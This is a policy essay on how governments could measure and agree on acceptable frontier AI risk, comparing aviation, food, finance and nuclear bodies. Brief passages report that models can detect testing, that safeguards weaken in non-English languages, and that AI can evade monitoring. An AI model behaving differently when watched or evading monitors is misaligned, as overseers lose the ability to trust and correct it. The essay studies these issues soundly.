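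Suppose Pelham's new model has 400 billion weights and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers and then multiply by six, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. In the EU, Pelham must notify the Commission and test the model for serious risks. California does not class it as a frontier model, so Pelham need not publish a report on it, although Pelham must still have a safety framework if it has trained a larger one. If Pelham then uses another 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model to write better software, the total exceeds California's threshold as well. Neither calculation includes the biological trial, which is the actual reason for concern.

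### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks, says he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left July's attack on Hugging Face outside the rules.

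*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the disclosed total includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. But a commenter there points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's most powerful ones may have used more. backslashN still thinks the news is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres, since a smaller, unmonitored one might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

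Lawmakers could lower the threshold. Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that a draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

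Both have a point. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. A fixed threshold would miss models as dangerous as today's best, while a falling one would cover more and more small companies. A revenue test like California's would exempt start-ups, including any whose models are dangerous.

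A model can also improve without further training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the scale of training would miss gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. His suggestion that larger-scale training might be "hitting a wall" now looks dated, but the warning still applies. The total number of operations used in training also doesn't show whether the training data included laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses.

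The big advantage of computing power is that a company can estimate it before the model exists. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine first, but they should not use it to decide which models are safe.

### Companies set the acceptable level

Once a model is above the line, someone must decide whether its risks are acceptable. For now this is mostly the provider's job, even in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice asks providers to proceed roughly as follows:

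1. For each serious risk, the provider defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The Code requires tiers for biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. The provider explains how it will use those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for errors.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with its own criteria.
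4. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risk again.

The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster, so a provider with lenient criteria could follow every step and release a model that a more cautious competitor would not. The European Commission receives the provider's framework and can require the provider to reduce a risk, so European officials may end up setting a minimum safety standard case by case.

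California's law works similarly. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities. The developer chooses what its framework commits it to, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking those commitments.

Companies revise these frameworks often. In the versions that the three best-known providers published in 2025, these were the first levels for biological weapons that brought stricter safeguards:

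| Company | Whom the model helps | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Enough, compared with the tools available in 2021, to let them create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly, in making or obtaining such a weapon and using it |
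| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low or medium resources | Enough, in set scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Pelham's trial could produce different verdicts under these similar-sounding wordings. OpenAI's might not cover the result, because no novice even completed a plan. Anthropic's might cover it if the help was "significant". Google's would require an estimate of how many people might die, which the trial doesn't provide.

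The companies also had very large disasters in mind. OpenAI's framework was meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas California's definition of a catastrophe starts just above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but fall below the scale OpenAI's framework was designed for.

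When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof matters more than the wording. In 2025, companies including Anthropic (for Claude Opus 4) and OpenAI (for its ChatGPT agent) added safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger. Another company could read the same results and wait for proof, and the science wouldn't show that this was wrong.

### Two governments, one set of odds

An invented calculation shows how governments can accept the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. Suppose independent testers convince two governments, A and B, of the following facts about Pelham's model:

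- Over a year, its release would add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a successful biological attack.
- Such an attack would kill a million people on average, so the expected number of extra deaths is 100.
- Faster vaccine research would save 60 lives, and the economy would gain $500 million.

Governments A and B both value a life saved at $10 million. A gives a death in an epidemic the same weight as any other death, but B gives it three times the weight because an epidemic would also close schools, overwhelm hospitals and frighten everyone who survived.

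| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the benefits | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Expected cost of an attack | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Balance | +$0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| Decision | Release | Hold back |

Neither government has made a mistake, and another trial that confirmed the same odds wouldn't change either one's mind. But they disagree only within a fairly narrow range, because Government A would accept a probability of up to about 1 in 9,000 and B up to about 1 in 27,000. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, both would approve the release, and if it were 1 in 1,000, both would stop it. Pelham's testers could easily be unsure by that much, so better measurement might settle more arguments than philosophical agreement would.

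Safeguards can also lead the two governments to the same decision. If a filter on biology questions cut the risk to 1 in 40,000 without reducing the benefits, both would let Pelham go ahead, even if they still disagreed about how bad an epidemic would be.

The disagreement becomes much larger if a government ignores foreigners. For example, its country might have 4% of the world's population, roughly the American share, and receive half of the model's benefits. If an epidemic killed people evenly around the world, only four of the 100 expected deaths would be among its own citizens. With A's values, it would accept a risk of about 1 in 730, more than 12 times the risk A would accept. Such a government would accept no additional risk if its country got none of the benefits.

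This seems to be the hardest part of Pelham's case. The American government could approve a release that was good for Americans and bad for Indians, even if both governments valued their own citizens' lives equally. An international authority couldn't make officials care about foreigners, but it could publish the expected harm to each country. India could then demand stronger safeguards or a guaranteed share of the vaccines, and the two governments might reach an agreement without sharing any values.

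Real decisions would be messier, because there are no past AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate the probability. Aviation has a long record of flights and failures, and European and American regulators both aim to limit catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to about one in a billion flight hours. Governments can therefore agree on a number for acceptable risk when they have good data and the same people get the benefit and take the risk, but frontier AI currently meets neither condition.

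### What governments have measured together

Government AI institutes have made a modest start on shared measurement. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the network's technical task and doesn't imply that the network decides what is safe enough.

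Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising text. The institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's results. Two governments unaware of this might mistake a difference between their test settings for a disagreement about how dangerous the model is.

In a larger exercise in 2025, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They checked whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or let users get around their safeguards. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The institutes used another AI model to grade many of the answers, but its grades differed from those of the human graders often enough that the institutes wanted people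 to keep checking them.

Later in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. They were mainly studying how to run such tests, and the results weren't meant to rank the models. None of these exercises came close to a shared decision on whether to release a model. The nearest precedent is probably from late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release.

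China was not among the network's founders, and an authority over all providers would have limited use for a risk measurement that the Chinese government rejects. A Chinese state research academy has started its own effort. At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, it invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources, Tanner and colleagues report. If both groups ran some of the same tests, governments could at least find out whether American and Chinese laboratories get the same results.

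The science of measuring AI risk is still weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UN's Scientific Panel also found gaps in how people measure risk before release. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the two reports as a sign of growing agreement about which risks matter. Governments have to start by agreeing on that, though agreeing on the size of each risk is harder.

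### OpenAI's proposed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different kind of threshold, based on how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens (words or parts of words) that come next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

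Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that new abilities emerge mainly as a model's loss falls. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to lower the loss past a certain point until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage and raises a problem with the arithmetic.

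Companies divide words into tokens differently, so two models that predict equally well can have different perplexities. Suppose two models each give the next word a one-in-16 chance. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16, while the other splits it into two tokens, each with a one-in-four chance, and has a perplexity of 4. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a shared limit. OpenAI's researchers replied that this is easy to adjust for. Scoring both models per character would remove most of the difference.

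Anthropic's chief scientist raised more serious objections on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool. But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, he had three main concerns:

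- **Missed progress.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 yet scores lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Cheating.** A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker.
- **A push in a riskier direction.** Companies that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

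OpenAI's own scores support the complaint that the measure misses progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the newer model was far more capable (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). They have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR still welcome the measure as one of several.

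Pachocki and Kaplan may disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun publishing some relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It has also talked with OpenAI about the pace of development, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

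Even with a good yardstick, someone would still have to decide where to set the limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI supported Pachocki's idea on 30 November and said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their post didn't include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rule.

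They did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This could appeal to governments that disagree about acceptable risk, since neither a cautious government nor an ambitious one has much to gain from a model it can't supervise. But no monitor catches everything, so governments would have to decide whether catching 99% of dangerous actions is enough. They might weigh the other 1% as differently as A and B weigh an epidemic.

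### How to find out

Governments could test within a year whether they can agree on the size of a risk, which is the technical half of the question. Institutes from the United States, Britain, China and India could each run the same biological trial on the same model, with separate groups of novices, and exchange results only when all four had finished. If their estimates of how much danger the model adds were close, an international body could reasonably take over the measuring. If the estimates differed tenfold, it would be too early to ask any authority for a single number.

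To test the other half, each government could write down in advance which results would make it stop a release, without knowing whose model the institutes would examine. If the four governments' thresholds were close together, a common threshold would be realistic, at least for biological weapons. If they were far apart, the authority should stick to measuring and let the governments bargain over safeguards. The most revealing result would be a government abandoning a strict threshold after learning that one of its own companies had made the model.

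## What existing international bodies do when members disagree

International bodies already write rules on aircraft, food, banks and nuclear material, and most plans for an AI authority borrow from at least one of them. The plans usually describe how these bodies work when their members cooperate. How these bodies respond when a member rejects a standard is more useful to study, because the four governments judging Pelham's model could agree on a test and still refuse to accept the same limit.

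### Aviation and the right to differ

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences, aircraft design and air traffic control. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), covers civil aircraft but not military ones.

A Council of 36 states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members object. All members elect the Council, but they must give adequate representation to the states most important to air transport, those that provide the most facilities for it, and every major region. An AI body could use a similar formula to make seats for the United States and China very likely without giving either a veto.

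ICAO's standards are binding, but Article 38 of the treaty lets a government depart from them by notifying a difference:

1. A government that can't follow a standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, must tell ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, the government has 60 days to say that it won't change its own rules.
2. ICAO informs every other member of the difference.
3. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of an international standard, the certificate or licence must say how.
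4. Other members have to accept certificates that meet ICAO's minimum standards. They may refuse entry to an aircraft or pilot whose papers record a shortfall.

A government can depart from an international aviation standard without persuading anyone that the difference is justified, but it loses the guarantee that other countries will accept its planes and pilots.

The United States uses this right freely. The FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* lists enough differences to fill a short book. Much of the list concerns vocabulary, such as "airport" instead of "aerodrome", but other entries matter more. For example, the United States applies its age limit of 65 to pilots at the big airlines but not to pilots on other commercial flights. Some pilots who gained their experience in ways ICAO doesn't recognise get an American licence stating that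 they don't meet ICAO's requirements.

Other countries' notices are less reliable. ICAO asks governments to state whether each rule that differs from its standard is stricter, but many don't know which of their rules differ. Audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting differences, according to the entry for ICAO's manual on the subject in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical documents. A country that reports no differences may follow every standard, or it may not have checked.

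ICAO audits national regulators partly for this reason. Their average score reached 69% in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, and the main weaknesses included a shortage of qualified staff. *Safety Audit Results* explains that when auditors find a serious failure of oversight, they send the details to every member so that each can decide what to do.

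ICAO has formal penalties too. Its Council can rule on disputes between members. If a state defies a final ruling, the Assembly must suspend its votes, and if an airline does, all members must close their airspace to it. But governments hardly ever use this procedure. *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024), relying on a 2008 book, reports that no state had ever brought a case over another's failure to follow the technical standards. The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, when it found that Russia had broken the treaty in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 nearly 11 years earlier. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an appeal in a dispute between states suspends the decision until the court rules.

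Aquilina would let ICAO's secretary general bring cases against states that ignore audit findings. This would help with stubborn governments, though he accepts that many poorer ones lack the money and staff to fix their problems.

### The American ratings

Most of the pressure comes from other countries. ICAO (2022) reminded its members that they must check foreign airlines flying in their territory and act where safety requires it. In the best-known system for this, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, as the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes. A team that includes inspectors and a lawyer typically spends a week with the regulator and uses a checklist to review eight areas, such as its laws, its staff and how it resolves safety problems.

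A country that fails in any area gets a Category 2 rating. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones or start selling seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA rates the regulator, not the airlines, so a careful airline can lose business because of its government's failings. Trager and colleagues also propose judging states rather than companies in their plan for AI.

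The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored the higher rating in September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not add routes to their largest foreign market, while their American competitors could. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from that April, puts Bangladesh and a group of small Caribbean states in Category 2.

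In *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the FAA reported that 90% of rated countries met ICAO's standards and called this broad evidence of the programme's effectiveness. The figure probably overstates that effectiveness, because the FAA can drop a country from the list once its airlines have stopped serving the United States and its regulator has long been out of contact. But Mexico's experience suggests that the programme does put commercial pressure on countries.

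Ho and colleagues compare a possible ban on AI imports from uncertified countries to states barring flights from countries without ICAO certification. The actual aviation system is less strict. ICAO audits countries but doesn't certify them, and a bad rating from the United States stops a country's airlines from adding flights there but lets them keep existing ones. The European Union comes closer, since it bans unsafe airlines and sometimes every airline a country has certified.

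No foreign government has the same leverage over American aviation. This mattered in March 2019, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft and at first let it keep flying. China grounded it the day after the Ethiopian crash, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. Investigators found that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Foreign governments had trusted the home regulator too much, but once they stopped, each could still protect people in its own airspace.

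Notified differences could work well for AI tests. If an international standard called for 200 novices in a biological trial and India accepted trials with 50, India could tell the other governments, and they would know to treat its results with caution. Notices would help much less with decisions about releasing models, because a country that can refuse an aircraft it distrusts has no similar way to keep out an epidemic that someone started with a model another government allowed.

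### Food: a voluntary standard with legal consequences

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards, including limits on how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Two UN agencies founded it in 1963, and 188 countries and the EU belong. Its standards are voluntary, but they gained legal weight in 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect. The agreement works roughly like this:

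- If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, trade law presumes that the rule is legal.
- A country may choose stricter protection if it has scientific grounds, which normally means an assessment of the risk.
- If the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally, but it must look for more evidence and review its rule within a reasonable time.
- Other countries can challenge a rule at the WTO. If they win and the rule stays, they can get permission to put tariffs on the offender's exports.

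The longest dispute under these rules was over beef. American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster, and the European Community banned meat from such cattle in 1989. In 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated five of the hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban at the WTO.

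The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Europe in 1998. It held that Europe could aim for more protection than Codex offered and could rely on respected scientists who were in the minority. But Europe still needed a risk assessment that supported this particular ban, and its studies mostly dealt with the dangers of hormones in general, not with residues in meat from treated cattle.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef even after the WTO ruled against it. In 1999 the WTO let the United States impose penalties worth $116.8 million a year and let Canada impose a smaller amount. The United States put 100% tariffs on products such as Roquefort cheese. The EU commissioned more studies and argued that they justified its rules, and the dispute went on for another decade. The ban is still in place, but in a 2009 settlement the EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle without tariffs,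 and the United States agreed to phase out its penalties.

Codex members had the same disagreement over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Codex's scientific advisers considered small residues safe. The EU and China, which both banned the drug, opposed a standard, and adoption was delayed for four years after the draft was ready. In July 2012 Codex approved it by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

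Neither the EU nor China dropped its ban on ractopamine after losing the vote. American pork companies adapted to the bans, which influenced American farms more than the international standard did. Tyson, for example, announced in 2019 that it would stop buying pigs raised on ractopamine, because China was buying a lot of pork and wouldn't accept the drug.

These cases are the closest parallel to the disagreement over Pelham's model. Codex's scientists gave all the governments the same assessment, but the governments split over whether any avoidable risk was worth taking for cheaper meat. A vote of 69 to 67 settled the text of the standard, but governments still disagreed about the risk. Deciding by such a narrow vote may also have made Codex look more like a political body than a scientific one.

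Trade law handled the disagreement fairly well in one respect, because Europe could keep a rule its voters wanted and pay for it, though a poorer country might not have been able to afford that. The law also pushed Europe to present its objection as scientific, although many Europeans simply disliked the idea of hormones in beef. Governments could be more honest under an AI agreement that let them say they accepted the measurements and still wanted a lower risk.

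The bigger problem is that these trade rules restrain governments that are too strict but can't make lax ones stricter. A similar agreement on AI could make India justify demanding more safeguards than an international standard required, but it couldn't stop a government from letting Pelham release a dangerous model with no safeguards.

### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, puts pressure on lax countries. It has only 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, even though no treaty requires them to. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the organisation adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

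Specialists from other governments review each country's laws and how well those laws work. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public "grey list" until it completes the plan. South Africa joined the list in February 2023, had to complete 22 actions, and left in October 2025. The most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a separate "black list".

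Grey-listing carries no automatic penalty. Foreign banks do most of the damage, because they ask more questions about payments from a listed country or stop dealing with some of its customers. Economists disagree about how large the damage is:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, 2021, for the International Monetary Fund | Money flowing into developing and emerging economies | A fall of 7.6% of yearly economic output on average |
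| Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016 | Number of payments between countries | Up to 10% fewer payments into grey-listed countries, with no change in payments out |
| Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017 | International bank flows | No general effect |

The results are hard to compare because the studies measured different flows over different years. Countries also tend to be listed when they have other problems, so economists have to estimate what would have happened without the listing. An effect of 7.6% of output would worry a finance minister, but it is the highest of the three estimates and probably shouldn't be the basis for predictions about AI.

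The list seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. Its effect on crime is much less clear. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the whole system of money-laundering rules deprives criminals of less than 0.1% of their money. An AI authority could have the same problem if it judged its success by how many governments had passed AI laws rather than by how many dangerous models those laws had stopped.

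Powerful members get gentler treatment. In 2006 and again in 2016, FATF's reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. Congress did not pass a law to fix this until 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF has never put the United States on its grey list.

An AI grey list would also need companies to act on it, as banks do with the financial one. Banks avoid risky customers largely because their regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. Chip makers and cloud companies would have little reason to avoid a country with a weak AI regulator unless their own governments punished them for doing business there.

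### Banks and the problem of waiting for each other

Central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions meet in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision to set banking standards, such as how much of their own money banks must have to absorb losses. The standards have no legal force until governments adopt them. Members review one another's rules. In 2014 they judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but the EU suffered no penalty.

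The committee still achieved a lot after the 2008 financial crisis, when most governments wanted safer banks and adopted much of what it proposed. It has been less successful as memories of the crisis have faded. In December 2017 its members agreed on the last part of their reforms, to take effect in 2022, and later delayed the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, but banks fiercely opposed them, and the regulators had not adopted final rules by the end of 2025. Britain postponed its version to 2027, and the EU postponed the part on trading risks. Both cited uncertainty about what the United States would do.

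The same thing seems likely to happen to a voluntary agreement on AI. Every government could sincerely support the standard and still wait for its competitors to apply it first. A major accident might make governments willing to act, as the financial crisis did, but that willingness might not last the years it takes to write and adopt the rules.

### The nuclear agency's two jobs

People who want "an IAEA for AI" often don't say which part of the International Atomic Energy Agency they mean. The agency, founded in 1957, advises on nuclear safety and inspects countries to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The two jobs have very different legal force.

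The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards cover subjects such as reactor design and emergency planning. They bind the agency in its own work and countries in projects it assists, but otherwise national regulators can choose whether to adopt them. A separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, requires its members to report on their power plants and discuss one another's reports. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade older reactors. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

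The inspections, known as safeguards, are much stricter. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors count it, take samples, and install cameras and seals. Inspectors work to set quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The inspectors don't check whether a reactor is safe, so a badly run one could pass as long as all its fuel was there.

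If an AI agency had both jobs, its safety staff could advise Pelham's regulators on how to run the biological trial, and its inspectors could check whether Pelham had secretly trained a larger model than it declared. If the agency were set up like the nuclear one, neither group would decide whether Pelham could release the model.

The agency also can't impose severe penalties by itself. Trager and colleagues point out that it refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months later. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended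 its cooperation with the inspectors.

The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily and only at some civilian sites. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect nearly every country except those with the most advanced providers.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Members | Force of its rules | Room to differ | Who checks | What a country risks by refusing |
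|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 193 states | Binding | Wide, if a state notifies the difference | ICAO's auditors and foreign regulators | Bad publicity and limits on its airlines |
| Codex, with the WTO | 189 in Codex, 166 in the WTO | Codex standards are voluntary; WTO rules are binding | Stricter rules need scientific grounds | Trading partners, who can bring a case | Tariffs on its exports |
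| FATF | 40, though its standards reach over 200 jurisdictions | No legal force | Some choice of method, little choice of aim | Other governments | Grey-listing and wary foreign banks |
| Basel Committee | Authorities from 28 jurisdictions | No legal force | Wide in practice | Other members | Criticism |
| IAEA safety standards | About 180 states | Mostly advisory | Wide | Experts, usually by invitation | Usually nothing |
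| IAEA safeguards | Nearly every state, with exemptions for nuclear powers | Binding | Very little for states without nuclear weapons | International inspectors | Referral to the Security Council |

How much a country suffers for ignoring a rule depends little on whether the rule is law. FATF's recommendations aren't law, yet finance ministers fear its grey list. A state can depart from one of ICAO's standards by sending a notice, even though those standards are law. The painful penalties mostly come from countries and companies that can refuse to trade. This is encouraging for the plan to tie AI market access to common standards, but all these systems are weakest against the United States and other powers that everyone wants to trade with.

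### What would and wouldn't carry over to AI

Accident investigation looks like one of the easiest features to copy. Under the aviation treaty, the country where a foreign aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the country that registered the aircraft can send observers and must receive the findings. A similar rule for AI would have helped Australia in 2026, when an OpenAI agent accessed its government's health statistics. Australian officials would have led the inquiry, and American officials could have observed. But most countries would also need help to investigate an AI incident properly. Accident investigation had one of the lowest scores in ICAO's recent audits, about 56%, according to its *USOAP Report 2022 2024*.

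A new ICAO standard usually takes about two years, which is tolerable for aircraft designs that stay in service for decades but too slow for AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI organisation might need to work with faster expert bodies. The organisation could also keep up better if governments agreed on the aims in a treaty and let technical staff change the tests without further ratification.

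AI is also much easier to copy than anything these bodies regulate. Inspectors can measure plutonium stocks, and a country can ground an aircraft or stop a shipment of beef at a port. But a copy of a model's weights can cross a border in minutes, and withholding market access afterwards can't bring it back. Comparisons with these bodies therefore work best for rules that apply before release, while the provider still has the only copy.

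Most airlines, meat producers and banks are private, and international standards reach them through national law, so private ownership of AI providers is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The harder problem, as the 737 MAX showed, is that a regulator that depends on a company's own engineers may miss a fault, and foreign regulators that depend on that regulator will miss it too. Frontier AI regulators probably depend on companies even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. An international AI body would need some testers of its own, or at least the right to ask a second government to repeat an important test.

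None of these bodies governs speech. Codex sets limits on drug residues in pork, but it doesn't decide whether a country may ban pork for religious reasons. The WTO came closer in 2009, when it ruled on a case the United States had brought against China over imported books, films and music. China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import some of these products, partly so they could screen the content. The Appellate Body ruled against China because the government could do the screening itself. The United States had not challenged the censorship, and the judges did not decide what China could censor. A trade body might similarly require a country to apply the same AI speech rules to foreign and domestic providers. Pelham could then demand equal treatment in China, but it would still have to block its accurate answer there.

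## Would the United States and China accept an outside authority?

The United States and China produced almost nine-tenths of the notable AI models of 2024, and they hold about the same share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An authority that couldn't bind them would govern only about a tenth of either. Its members could bar Pelham from selling its new model in their markets, but they couldn't stop Pelham from training it, or a Chinese competitor from publishing a similar one for anyone to download.

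Both countries have accepted outside inspectors before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit private chemical plants in both countries. The United States attached conditions. Its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. But by 1997 neither government much wanted chemical weapons. Both want to lead in AI, so accepting inspections of their AI companies would be a much bigger concession.

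### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed it in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including runaway agents and non-state attackers.

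The White House announced the result late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions are nearly identical, and both include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. But the American version concerns "Super Intelligence (SI)" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one concerns "AI" and promises it "in November 2026".

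*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's own documents evidently don't use the term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a literal reader could conclude that the dialogue, as the White House describes it, doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. That reading is probably wrong, because Trump uses the term for all AI, but the wording leaves room for the kind of misunderstanding the agreement is meant to prevent.

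It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next session as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have published an agenda or a result by early December.

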